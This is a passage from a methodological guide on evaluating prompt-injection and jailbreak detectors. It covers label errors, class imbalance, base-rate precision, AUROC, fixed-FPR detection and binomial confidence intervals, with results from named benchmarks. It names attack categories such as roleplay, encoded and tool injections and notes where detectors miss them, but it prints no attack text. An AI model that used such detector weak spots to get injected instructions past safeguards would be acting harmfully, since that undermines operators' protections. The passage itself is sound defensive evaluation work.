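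Shire and Kim treat their one disagreement about harmlessness as a label-error rate of 0.5%. That is probably too low. The first author had already judged three of the 200 prompts not clearly harmless, so an estimate of 1.5% to 2% fits the audit better. A mislabeled attack in this set also lowers the measured FPR if the detector misses it, contrary to their argument that it can only raise the FPR. For example, a detector that flags 60 of 196 harmless prompts has an FPR of 30.6%. If the set also contains four unrecognized attacks and the detector passes them all, the measured FPR is 60 of 200, or 30.0%. Neither point changes the conclusion that these detectors flag far too many hard-benign prompts.

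Cohen's kappa in its basic form requires one label per prompt. For PIAtlas, which allows several, Damianakis and Psounis used micro-F1, the F1 measure calculated over all labels and prompts together. A language model had assigned the labels, and the first author checked them by labeling 300 records without seeing the model's answers. Micro-F1 was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. These scores are higher than a kappa of 0.758 partly because micro-F1 does not correct for chance agreement. Based on the published class shares, giving every benchmark template the single label "instruction manipulation" would score about 0.68.

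### Label errors in a small category

Suppose that two of the 12 roleplay attacks in the running example are really harmless creative requests. The category then has 10 attacks, and its detection rate depends on what the detector did with the two mislabeled prompts:

- if it flagged both, the rate is 5 of 10, or 50%
- if it flagged one, the rate is 6 of 10, or 60%
- if it passed both, the rate is 7 of 10, or 70%

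If the detector flagged k of n prompts labeled as attacks, but m of those n prompts are harmless, its true detection rate on the remaining attacks lies between (k − m) / (n − m) and k / (n − m), provided that it flagged at least m prompts and passed at least m. Two mislabeled prompts affect this rate much less in a large category than in a small one.

| Category | Reported detection rate | Range if two prompts are harmless |
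|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 68 of 70 (97.1%) | 97.1% to 100% |
| Encoded attacks | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 89.3% to 96.4% |
| Roleplay attacks | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 50% to 70% |
| Tool injections | 8 of 8 (100%) | 100% (6 of 6) |

The tool-injection rate cannot move because the detector flagged all eight prompts, but the evaluator would have only six attacks to support it.

Errors in the opposite direction widen the range. If two of the 20 creative requests are really roleplay attacks, they belong in the category too. With two prompts leaving the category and two joining it, the detection rate could be as low as 5 of 12 (41.7%) or as high as 9 of 12 (75%).

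A confidence interval describes how much a rate might vary because the evaluator sampled these prompts and not others, and it assumes that every label is right. Collecting more prompts narrows the interval but does not correct label errors. If the evaluator used the same procedure to collect 120 prompts labeled as roleplay attacks, the detector flagged 70, and 20 of the 120 were really harmless, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the harmless prompts were flagged.

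Two errors in 12 prompts is a plausible assumption. The annotators in Shire and Kim's category audit disagreed on 19% of attacks, which would be two or three prompts in 12. They disagreed about the type of attack rather than whether the prompt was harmless, but removing two prompts from the roleplay category because they belong in another attack category also leaves a detection rate between 50% and 70%.

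Label errors tend to affect difficult prompts more than easy ones. When Abdelnabi and colleagues reviewed 200 of their language model's labels by hand, they found two mistakes, both attacks so indirect that the model had labeled them as non-attacks. An evaluator who relied on those labels would leave out two attacks that a detector might also miss, so the detection rate would look slightly too high.

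Correcting the labels can itself bias the results. An evaluator who sees that a detector flagged 7 of the 12 prompts in a category will naturally reread the five it missed. If two of them turn out to be harmless, removing them raises the rate to 70%. Rereading only the missed prompts can never lower the rate, because any harmless prompts among the seven flagged ones still count as detections. To avoid this bias, annotators should recheck the whole category without knowing which prompts the detector flagged.

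### Injections and jailbreaks under one label

A data set may define a label more broadly than the evaluator intended, even when annotators apply the definition consistently. In a 5,000-prompt benchmark from the company Qualifire, the "jailbreak" label covers both prompt injections and jailbreaks centered on roleplay, according to *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by HiddenLayer, which develops its own detector. HiddenLayer recommends the benchmark and considers its labels fairly accurate, but an evaluator who wants to measure only prompt injection has to separate the two kinds of attack.

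Training a detector on such a mixture teaches it to flag both. *Sentinel* (Ivry and Nahum, 2025) describes a detector that Qualifire trained on a range of attacks, including roleplay and attempts to hijack the model's instructions. Mixed labels can also spread from one data set to another. Shire and Kim took 676 of their attacks from Qualifire's benchmark and kept the original labels, so some of the roleplay attacks in PIDS-Bench may be jailbreaks that involve no application instructions to override.

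Defining prompt injection to exclude jailbreaks can remove a whole category of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis examined 24 attack templates from Agent-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark for AI agents, and found that 20 were jailbreaks aimed at the model's safety training. About 16 of the 24 use scenario framing. The four that qualify as prompt injections use only plain instruction manipulation, so an evaluator who excluded the jailbreaks would have no roleplay attacks left from this source.

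Labels for harmless prompts can also be too broad. HiddenLayer warns that the supposedly harmless group in one collection of 535,000 prompts includes some that are not consistently acceptable. A detector that flags those prompts will appear to raise false alarms. Another collection in the review labels harmless prompts, injections and direct requests for harmful content separately, so evaluators can decide how to count the harmful requests.

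### Dropping disputed prompts

Removing every prompt whose label is disputed makes the remaining labels more reliable. It also makes the test easier, because disputed prompts often look both harmless and hostile.

In the running example, suppose that annotators disagree about four of the 12 roleplay attacks and six of the 20 creative requests. The detector does badly on these prompts, flagging one of the four attacks and four of the six requests. Excluding them makes the same detector look much better at distinguishing creative requests from roleplay attacks, because its detection rate on roleplay rises from 58.3% to 75% (6 of 8) and its FPR on creative requests falls from 25% to 7.1% (1 of 14).

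Giarrusso and colleagues removed ambiguous cases when they tested GPT-5 as a jailbreak detector. They started with the 185 conversations in which a student had succeeded, then excluded those that attacked the application's infrastructure, because judging whether the user had malicious intent would be "subjective". That left 91 conversations. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts, or 78.0% when its instructions included the taxonomy. The excluded tasks asked students to get around restrictions in the system prompt, reveal a hidden word or extract parts of the prompt. These tasks are the closest to prompt injection, so the two detection rates are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 detects prompt injection.

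Researchers sometimes exclude whole data sets. *PromptSleuth* (2025), which proposes a detector based on what a text is meant to achieve, omits results on several public data sets because of their "questionable labeling quality" and limited use by other researchers. The decision may be sound, but readers cannot tell how much the omitted results would have changed the paper's conclusions.

Evaluators can instead keep disputed prompts and publish the disagreement. Rahman, Mondol and colleagues (2025) did this in a data set of 3,000 prompts, also named *PromptShield* but unrelated to the benchmark by Jacob and colleagues. They give all three annotators' labels along with the majority vote, so other researchers can recalculate a detection rate from each annotator's labels. They also label ambiguous prompts "Suspicious." If an evaluator counts those prompts as neither attacks nor harmless, they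 are left out of both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so the results need a separate row for them. In the running example, that row would show 10 disputed prompts, of which the detector flagged five.

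## How class imbalance changes the reported figures

Even if every label is correct, the results in the running example depend on how many prompts of each kind the evaluator collected. The test set has four harmless prompts for every attack, while real traffic may have hundreds, and this ratio affects precision, F1 and accuracy. The overall detection rate depends on the mix of attack categories. The test set has 70 direct overrides and only 8 tool injections, and real attackers may use a different mix.

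### Precision at different base rates

Suppose the invented detector checks 100,000 prompts in live traffic, and 1,000 of them (1%) are attacks. If its error rates stay the same as on the test set, it flags 917 of the attacks and 2,475 of the 99,000 harmless prompts. Only 917 of its 3,392 flags are attacks, so its precision is 27%, down from 90% on the test set. Precision falls because live traffic has 99 harmless prompts for every attack, while the test set has four.

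If π is the base rate, then

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same relationship is simpler in odds:

odds that a flagged prompt is an attack = π / (1 − π) × detection rate / FPR

The invented detector is 36.7 times as likely to flag an attack as it is to flag a harmless prompt (0.917/0.025). A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a prompt is an attack by 36.7. On the test set, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9.2:1, and in the live traffic they rise from 1:99 to about 0.37:1.

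Shire and Kim made this calculation for their two neural detectors, both of which had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data. The table also includes the invented detector.

| Harmless prompts : attacks | DeBERTa | DistilBERT | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 89.3% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| 99 : 1 | 43.1% | 28.4% | 27.0% |
| 999 : 1 | 7.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

When harmless prompts outnumber attacks 999 to 1, about 13 of every 14 prompts that DeBERTa flags are harmless. Shire and Kim call the 999-to-1 ratio realistic but cite no traffic data for it. An operator can't easily estimate the share of attacks from the detector's output either. The hypothetical detector would flag 2.5% of traffic that contained no attacks, 2.6% if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, and 3.4% if one in 100 were. A small error in the assumed false positive rate would hide these differences.

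These precision figures also hold only if live harmless prompts resemble the ordinary ones in the test data. DeBERTa flagged 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections. If such prompts made up 5% of an application's harmless traffic, DeBERTa's overall FPR would roughly double, and its precision at 99 to 1 would fall from 43% to about 26%.

Operators can also use the formula to find the FPR they need. For half of the invented detector's flags to be attacks, its FPR would have to be 0.93% if attacks were 1% of traffic, and 0.09% if they were 0.1%. Improving the detection rate would help much less. Catching every attack would raise the detector's precision at a 1% base rate only from 27% to 29%.

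### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector labels correctly. It equals π × detection rate + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR), so it depends mostly on how well the detector labels the larger group. In the next table, the invented detector's error rates stay fixed and only the share of attacks changes. For comparison, the table includes a detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing.

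| Share of attacks | Precision | F1 | F1 if it flagged everything | Accuracy | Accuracy if it flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.7% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 92.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 97.3% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 94.6% | 50% |
| 20% | 90.2% | 0.91 | 0.33 | 96.3% | 80% |
| 1% | 27.0% | 0.42 | 0.02 | 97.4% | 99% |

A detector that flags nothing can have higher accuracy than a useful one when attacks are rare, and a detector that flags every input can have almost the same F1 as a useful one when most inputs are attacks.

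Some real detectors flag every input or none. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, tested nine detectors on paper reviews, résumés, emails and code. In all four tasks, two detectors had an FPR of 1.00 and missed no attacks, while two others had an FPR of 0.00 and missed every attack. These failures are obvious because the benchmark reports both error rates. A single accuracy or F1 figure on an unbalanced set could have made either pair look good.

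Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source detection tools on 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. All the attacks were prompt leaks, which try to make an application reveal its system prompt. They point out that a detector that flagged everything in this set would get an F1 of about 95.6% with an FPR of 100%. The table gives results for one component of each tool. Its last column applies the base-rate formula to the published rates.

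| Detector | Detection rate | FPR | Precision on the test set | F1 | Precision if 1% of traffic is attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, sentence by sentence | 100% | 15.7% | 98.6% | 0.99 | 6% |
| Vigil, threshold 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 0.98 | 41% |
| Rebuff, using GPT-3.5 | 91.4% | 49.9% | 95.3% | 0.93 | 2% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 91.7% | 0.96 | 1% |

Rebuff's F1 is calculated from its published precision and detection rate, and it differs from the 0.917 printed in the paper. Rebuff blocked half of the harmless prompts and still had a precision of 95%. LLM Guard and Vigil run the same ProtectAI model with different settings. LLM Guard has a slightly higher F1 than Vigil, although its false positive rate is eleven times as high.

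Gakh and Bahsi chose thresholds using Fβ to correct for the imbalance. Fβ is a version of F1 that can give precision more weight than the detection rate, and they set β to 1/11 to match the ratio of harmless prompts to attacks. Fβ does rank Vigil (0.998) above LLM Guard (0.986). However, with β this small, Fβ is almost the same as precision, and a detector that flags every prompt still scores 0.917 on this test set. Reporting the FPR would be clearer.

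The same problem is harder to see in a test set that combines several sources. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 prompts, 88.2% of which were attacks.

| Source | Harmless | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | 0 | 526 |
| BIPIA | 53 | 36,075 |
| NotInject | 89 | 0 |
| PIDS-Bench | 5,488 | 5,380 |
| **Total** | **5,630** | **41,981** |

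Because 88% of the prompts in this set are attacks, flagging everything would give an accuracy of 88% and an F1 of 0.94. GPT-5.5, instructed to estimate the probability of an attack, was the best detector at ranking prompts, but its published errors imply an accuracy of about 83% and an F1 of 0.90 at the default threshold. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 was more likely to flag a harmless prompt (14.3%) than an attack (9.2%). Even so, about 83% of its flags were attacks, compared with the 88% expected from flagging prompts at random.

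### AUROC and the precision-recall curve

Some evaluators avoid choosing a threshold by measuring how well a detector ranks prompts. They calculate the detection rate and FPR at every possible threshold and plot one against the other to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, describes the area under this curve, AUROC, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For a detector, the positive cases are attacks. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

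AUROC does not change if an evaluator adds more harmless prompts of the same kind. That makes it easier to compare across test sets, but it also means that a detector can have a high AUROC and low precision. In PIDS-Bench, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.998 but a precision of only 7% at 999 harmless prompts to 1 injection. AUROC also gives equal weight to every part of the FPR range, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would accept.

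The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, and the area under it is called AUPRC. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the base rate, the share of attacks in the test set. That share is 0.88 in the test by Lan and colleagues, so the smaller Prompt Guard 2's AUPRC of 0.908 is barely better than chance. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.714. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the high AUPRC values partly reflect the share of attacks.

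Many researchers prefer AUPRC for unbalanced data. *Metrics reloaded* warns that AUROC neglects precision on such data, and advises treating the rare class as positive when using average precision, a close relative of AUPRC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the general claim that AUPRC is better for comparing models on unbalanced data. It shows that AUPRC can unduly favor improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more common.

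Both warnings apply to the pooled test. Attacks are the common class there, so AUPRC doesn't measure how well a detector finds something rare. The BIPIA subset is 99.9% attacks, so it is the kind of subgroup AUPRC can favor. AUPRC on a more balanced test set doesn't indicate precision in live traffic either. DeBERTa's AUPRC was 0.9985 in PIDS-Bench, where slightly more than half the prompts were attacks.

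Pooling sources can distort AUROC too. In Lan and colleagues' test, about 84% of the attack-harmless pairs combine an attack from BIPIA with a harmless prompt from PIDS-Bench, and only 13% come from a single source. BIPIA's injections sit inside content such as emails and tables, so a detector could rank most pairs correctly, or incorrectly, by reacting to the type of document. *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses a less lopsided sample from BIPIA, with 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts, which is enough to calculate both error rates within that benchmark. Lan and colleagues describe their pooled results as a summary of one mixture, not a universal ranking, and also report results by data set.

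### Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate

A common remedy is to fix the FPR at a low value and report the detection rate there. The evaluator sorts the harmless prompts by score, sets the threshold so that no more than the permitted share score at or above it, and counts the attacks that do. In the running example, an FPR of at most 1% allows four false alarms among 480 harmless prompts. Suppose the detector catches 96 of the 120 attacks at that threshold. The detection rate falls from 91.7% to 80%, but precision at a 1% base rate rises from 27% to 49%.

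A detector that simply picks the more probable label treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally serious. Jacob and colleagues argue that, because most inputs are harmless, an operator has to keep the false positive rate (FPR) low first and then catch as many attacks as possible. They tested detectors at four FPRs, including Li and Liu's InjecGuard and Fmops, a smaller open-source detector.

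| Detector | AUROC | At 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues' detector | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at 1% FPR. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better when the FPR is low, but in their figures PromptGuard catches more attacks at 0.1% and fewer again at 0.05%. Because the ranking changes with the FPR, an evaluator should choose the FPR before seeing the results, based on what the application can tolerate.

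*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports similar reversals with F1. On a test set of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, the study's DeBERTa detector had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts), at 0.753. A detector combining RoBERTa, another neural model, with hand-written rules scored 0.750. At 1% FPR, however, DeBERTa caught 34% of the attacks and the combined detector caught 46%.

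Detection rates at 1% FPR vary widely in other recent results. The four detectors tested by Lan and colleagues caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. Shire and Kim's two detectors caught 98.4% and 96.3%. Their test data came from the same sources as their training data, and the threshold was set on ordinary harmless prompts. Jacob and colleagues measured PromptGuard's detection rate at 1% FPR as 12.8%, while its developer, Meta, had reported 71% on its own data.

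A detection rate of 0% at a low FPR can also mean that no suitable threshold exists. If a detector gives 2% of harmless prompts the highest possible score, it can only stay under a 1% FPR limit by flagging nothing. Jacob and colleagues recorded 0% in such cases, including for a smaller version of their own detector at 0.05% FPR. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at 1% FPR and 0.3% at 5% FPR when the harmless prompts came from NotInject.

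Even a 1% false positive rate (FPR) may be too high for an agent that reads many texts in one task. If false alarms were independent, an agent that checked 20 harmless tool outputs per task would hit at least one false alarm in 18% of tasks. It therefore helps to also report the share of tasks with at least one flagged output, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* does on a set of harmless tool outputs.

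Evaluators should fix the false positive rate rather than the detection rate. Lan and colleagues chose a threshold for GPT-5.5 to miss as few attacks as possible. At that threshold, GPT-5.5 missed none of the attacks in the data they used to set it, but it flagged 98.6% of the harmless prompts.

Evaluators should set the threshold on harmless prompts that they do not use to report results. Jacob and colleagues set theirs on the evaluation data and write that, in retrospect, they should have used the validation set. The number of harmless prompts also matters. *PVDetector* sets its 1% limit on false alarms using 100 queries, so a single false alarm decides where the threshold falls.

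### Common and rare attack categories

The overall detection rate of 91.7% in the running example is an average of the four category rates, weighted by the number of prompts in each. Direct overrides make up 58% of the attacks and roleplay attacks only 10%, so the weak roleplay result barely lowers it. In general,

overall detection rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … 

where r is the detection rate for a category, w is that category's share of all attacks, and the shares add up to 1. An evaluator can insert other shares without running the detector again.

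| Weights | Detection rate | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the test set (pooled average) | 91.7% | the share of attacks caught if real attacks have the same mix as the test set |
| 25% for each category (unweighted average) | 86.4% | the average performance across categories, however common each is |
| 50% roleplay, the rest in their original proportions | 76.9% | the share of attacks caught if attackers use roleplay half the time |

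The last row averages the detector's 95.4% detection rate on the other three categories (103 of 108 attacks) with 58.3%, which gives 76.9%. None of the three figures is the detector's true detection rate. The pooled average describes real performance only if the test set has a realistic mix of attacks, and evaluators often collect whatever attacks are easiest to find. The unweighted average stops a large category from hiding the result for a small one, but real attackers are unlikely to use every category equally often.

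The choice of weights matters most when a detector does well on some categories and badly on others. One component that Gakh and Bahsi tested matches fixed text patterns and caught 24.8% of their attacks. They had expected it to work on three of their eleven equally large attack classes, those with an undisguised instruction to ignore earlier text. If all its detections came from those three classes, it caught about 91% of the attacks in them and none in the other eight. Its overall rate could then be anything from 0% to 91%, depending on the mix of attacks. By contrast, DeBERTa's per-category rates in PIDS-Bench range only from 95.8% to 100%. Its average is 98.6% with the shares from the main collection and 99.0% with equal weights.

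The unweighted average is less stable than the pooled one when some categories are tiny. In the running example, the 12 roleplay attacks and 8 tool injections are a sixth of the attacks but carry half the weight in the unweighted average. One more missed tool injection would lower that average by 3.1 points, while one more missed direct override would lower it by 0.4. Either miss would lower the pooled average by 0.8 points. If the categories are reweighted to a mix that is half roleplay, each roleplay prompt changes the result by 4.2 points.

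The best solution is to collect more prompts in the rare categories, as Shire and Kim did when they aimed for 200 attacks in each.

Reweighting also assumes that the attacks within each category resemble the ones an application will face, and that attackers don't respond to the detector. An attacker who finds that roleplay often works will use it more. If an attacker used only roleplay, the expected detection rate would be 58.3%, the rate for that category. Evaluators who expect attackers to adapt should therefore report the lowest category rate alongside any average, and the number of prompts used to measure it.

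### Reweighting harmless prompts

The same method works for the FPR. Creative requests make up 20 of the 480 harmless prompts in the running example, or 4%. The detector flags 25% of them and 1.5% of the rest. If half of all harmless prompts were creative requests, as they might be in a story-writing application, the FPR would be about 13.3% instead of 2.5%. If roleplay also made up half of the attacks, and attacks were 1% of traffic, precision would be 5.5%.

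The new estimate uses the same detector and category rates as the 90% precision figure from the test set, but a more realistic mix of prompts. It relies heavily on the 12 roleplay attacks and 20 creative requests.

### Resampling and class weights in training

Developers often correct an imbalance in the training data by resampling, which repeats examples from a rare group or drops some from a common one. They can also use class weights, which make errors on the rare group count for more. Suppose a training set has 100 attacks and 9,900 harmless prompts. A detector that labeled everything harmless would be right 99% of the time, so training might produce one that misses most attacks. If each attack counted 99 times, labeling everything harmless would score only 50%. Developers can do the same for a rare attack category.

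Training on balanced classes also changes what a detector's scores mean. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector on roughly 10,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts. As with the skewed persona examples earlier, a detector trained on such data tends to overestimate how likely an attack is in live traffic. If there are 99 harmless prompts for every attack, a prompt with a score of 0.9 that is accurate on balanced data has only about an 8% chance of being an attack, and the score would have to be 0.99 for that chance to reach 50%. An operator can correct for this by raising the threshold.

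Neither method adds new information. Repeating 12 roleplay attacks ten times doesn't show the detector any new ways of writing one, and it may memorize the 12. The persona examples also remain skewed if a developer balances attacks and harmless prompts only across the whole training set. New examples can help much more. When Jacob and colleagues increased their training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, the detection rate at 1% FPR rose from 62.0% to 94.8%.

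Resampling a test set is a mistake. If the evaluator copied each of the 12 roleplay attacks ten times, the detection rate would still be 58.3%, but it would appear to come from 120 prompts. Dropping 360 harmless prompts to match the number of attacks, 120, would raise precision to about 97% but leave only about three false alarms for estimating the FPR. The base-rate formula gives the same 97% for a balanced set without discarding any data. Evaluators should keep every test prompt, count it once, and apply the weights when calculating the averages.

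## Confidence intervals for a category with few prompts

The detector in the running example flagged 7 of 12 roleplay attacks and all 8 tool injections. If the evaluator had collected 12 other roleplay attacks, the same detector might have flagged 5 of them, or 10. A confidence interval puts a range around the measured rate to account for this variation. The usual textbook formula works badly with so few prompts, but other formulas work better and are just as easy to use.

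### The binomial model

Suppose the detector would flag a share p of all the roleplay attacks that the evaluator could have collected. This share is the true detection rate. If the evaluator draws n of those attacks at random, the probability that the detector flags exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. This is the binomial distribution. A detector with a true rate of 80% would flag 7 or fewer of 12 attacks in about 7% of samples. The result in the running example would be bad luck for such a detector, but not extraordinary.

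The model assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance, labeled every prompt correctly and drew the prompts independently from the population of interest. The randomness comes from the choice of prompts, so the detector itself can be deterministic. In practice, evaluators take attacks from public collections or write their own, so p is at best the detection rate for attacks of that kind. Prompts derived from the same template are not independent, which makes any interval based on this model too narrow.

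### Four ways to calculate an interval

In the formulas below, p̂ is the measured rate k/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The Wald interval is the one in most textbooks:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The Wald interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal (bell-shaped) curve and estimates the curve's spread from the measured rate. If a detector is correct on 7 of 12 prompts, the 95% interval is 30–86%. If it is correct on 8 of 8, the estimated spread is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though eight prompts can't show that the detector is perfect.

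The Wilson interval also uses a normal curve, but calculates the spread from each candidate value of the true rate. It contains every p for which

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) / n

Solving this for p gives the two limits:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 of 12 prompts flagged, the interval is 32–81%. Its center is 56%, slightly below the measured 58%, because the formula pulls the estimate toward 50%. When the detector flags every prompt, the condition simplifies to p ≥ n / (n + z²). For 8 of 8, the lower bound is 8/11.84, so the interval is 68–100%.

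The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true rate at which the detector would flag k or more prompts in only 2.5% of samples. Its upper limit is the rate at which it would flag k or fewer in only 2.5%. Software finds them as quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

- lower limit = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0
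- upper limit = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), or 1 if k = n

This gives 28–85% for 7 of 12. For 8 of 8, the lower limit solves p⁸ = 0.025, which gives 63%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about p before the test. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution after k flags in n prompts is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the interval runs from its 2.5% to its 97.5% quantile. Two common choices are a = b = 1, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test, and a = b = ½, which gives the Jeffreys interval.

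| Method | 7 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 30–86% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 32–81% | 68–100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 28–85% | 63–100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 32–81% | 66–99.7% |

Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the Bayesian interval. People often wrongly interpret the other intervals the same way, but their 95% describes the procedure. If many evaluators each drew their own sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

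With few prompts, the prior can matter as much as the data. Suppose an evaluator expects a detection rate of about 90% and uses a Beta(9, 1) prior. If the detector then catches 7 of 12 roleplay attacks, the interval is 53–89%. This almost rules out the possibility that the detector misses most roleplay attacks, but only because of the evaluator's expectation. An evaluator who uses such a prior should say so and also give the interval from a uniform prior.

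### How often the intervals contain the true rate

An interval's coverage is the share of samples in which it contains the true rate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the exact coverage of the 95% Wald interval and found that it was erratic and often well below 95%. With 100 observations, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage can also be lower with a larger sample. At a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 observations and 91.9% with 40.

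For a category the size of roleplay, with 12 prompts, the 95% Wald interval covers a true rate of 50% in only 85.4% of samples. If the detector flags 3 of the 12, the interval ends at 49.5%, just short of the true rate. The interval therefore misses whenever the detector flags 3 or fewer, or 9 or more, which happens in 14.6% of samples. Coverage changes abruptly as the true rate varies because the detector can only flag a whole number of prompts, so a tiny change in the true rate can put it outside the interval for one of those numbers.

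Many textbooks permit the Wald interval if the sample contains at least five successes and five failures. The roleplay result, with 7 flagged and 5 missed, just meets this rule. Brown and colleagues reject such rules because meeting them does not guarantee good coverage.

The same exact calculation gives the coverage of three of the methods with 12 prompts at other true rates.

| True detection rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
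|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 80% | 91.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 95% | 45.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 98.6% | 15.6% | 84.4% | 98.8% |

The Wald interval performs worst for good detectors. A detector with a true rate of 95% flags all 12 attacks in 54% of samples, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, which excludes the true rate. The last row shows a weakness of the Wilson interval. When the true rate is 98.6%, a single miss puts the interval's upper limit just below that rate. Brown and colleagues describe these sharp drops in coverage near 0% and 100% and discuss a modified version that corrects them.

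"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples it recommends the Agresti-Coull interval for its simplicity. This interval is calculated by adding two successes and two failures to the counts and then applying the Wald formula. For 7 detections in 12 prompts, the result is 32–81%, the same as the Wilson interval. For 8 detections in 8 prompts, the result is 62–104%. Agresti-Coull is therefore a poor choice for a small category with no misses, since its upper limit can exceed 100%.

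*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar conclusions for classifiers. With fewer than 50 cases, Wald coverage was often around 92.5%, even at true rates of 50% to 70%. The paper describes the Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals as all reasonable. Clopper-Pearson coverage never fell below 95%, but the other two intervals were slightly narrower.

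The Wilson interval is a good default for a category rate. Clopper-Pearson is better when understating the uncertainty would have serious consequences, such as when a vendor guarantees a minimum detection rate. A Bayesian interval is useful when an evaluator has earlier results to include. The Wald interval is safe only with a large sample and a rate well away from 0% and 100%, and even then it has no real advantage over Wilson.

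| Group in the running example | Flagged | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 68 of 70 | 97.1% | 90.2–99.2% |
| Encoded attacks | 27 of 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% |
| Roleplay attacks | 7 of 12 | 58.3% | 32.0–80.7% |
| Tool injections | 8 of 8 | 100% | 67.6–100% |
| All attacks | 110 of 120 | 91.7% | 85.3–95.4% |
| Benign creative requests | 5 of 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% |
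| Other harmless prompts | 7 of 460 | 1.5% | 0.7–3.1% |
| All harmless prompts | 12 of 480 | 2.5% | 1.4–4.3% |

The detector could be missing almost a third of tool-injection attacks, so the security team has no basis for its plan to stop worrying about them. The case for retraining on roleplay attacks is stronger, because even at the upper limit of 81% the detector would miss about one in five. But the team can't tell where the miss rate for roleplay falls between a fifth and two thirds.

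### Simulations on small benchmarks

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using Wald intervals in language model evaluations. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples, but many recent benchmarks are small, and larger ones often consist of small subtasks. In one real benchmark of 20 questions, some Wald intervals extended beyond 0% or 100% and others had no width.

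To measure coverage, they drew 100 true success rates evenly from the range 0% to 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each, for a total of 80,000 test sets across the four sizes. They repeated the whole experiment five times. They then calculated intervals by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how many contained the true rate.

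With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower with smaller test sets, and an exact calculation for the same design puts it at about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with 3. Much of the loss comes from perfect and zero scores, which produce an interval with no width. When true rates are spread evenly, every score from 0 to n is equally likely, so half of all 3-question test sets produce such an interval.

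Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at all four sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They consider Clopper-Pearson too wide for general use. For F1, which is not a simple proportion, they recommend a Bayesian method. It simulates plausible values for the shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and calculates F1 from each set.

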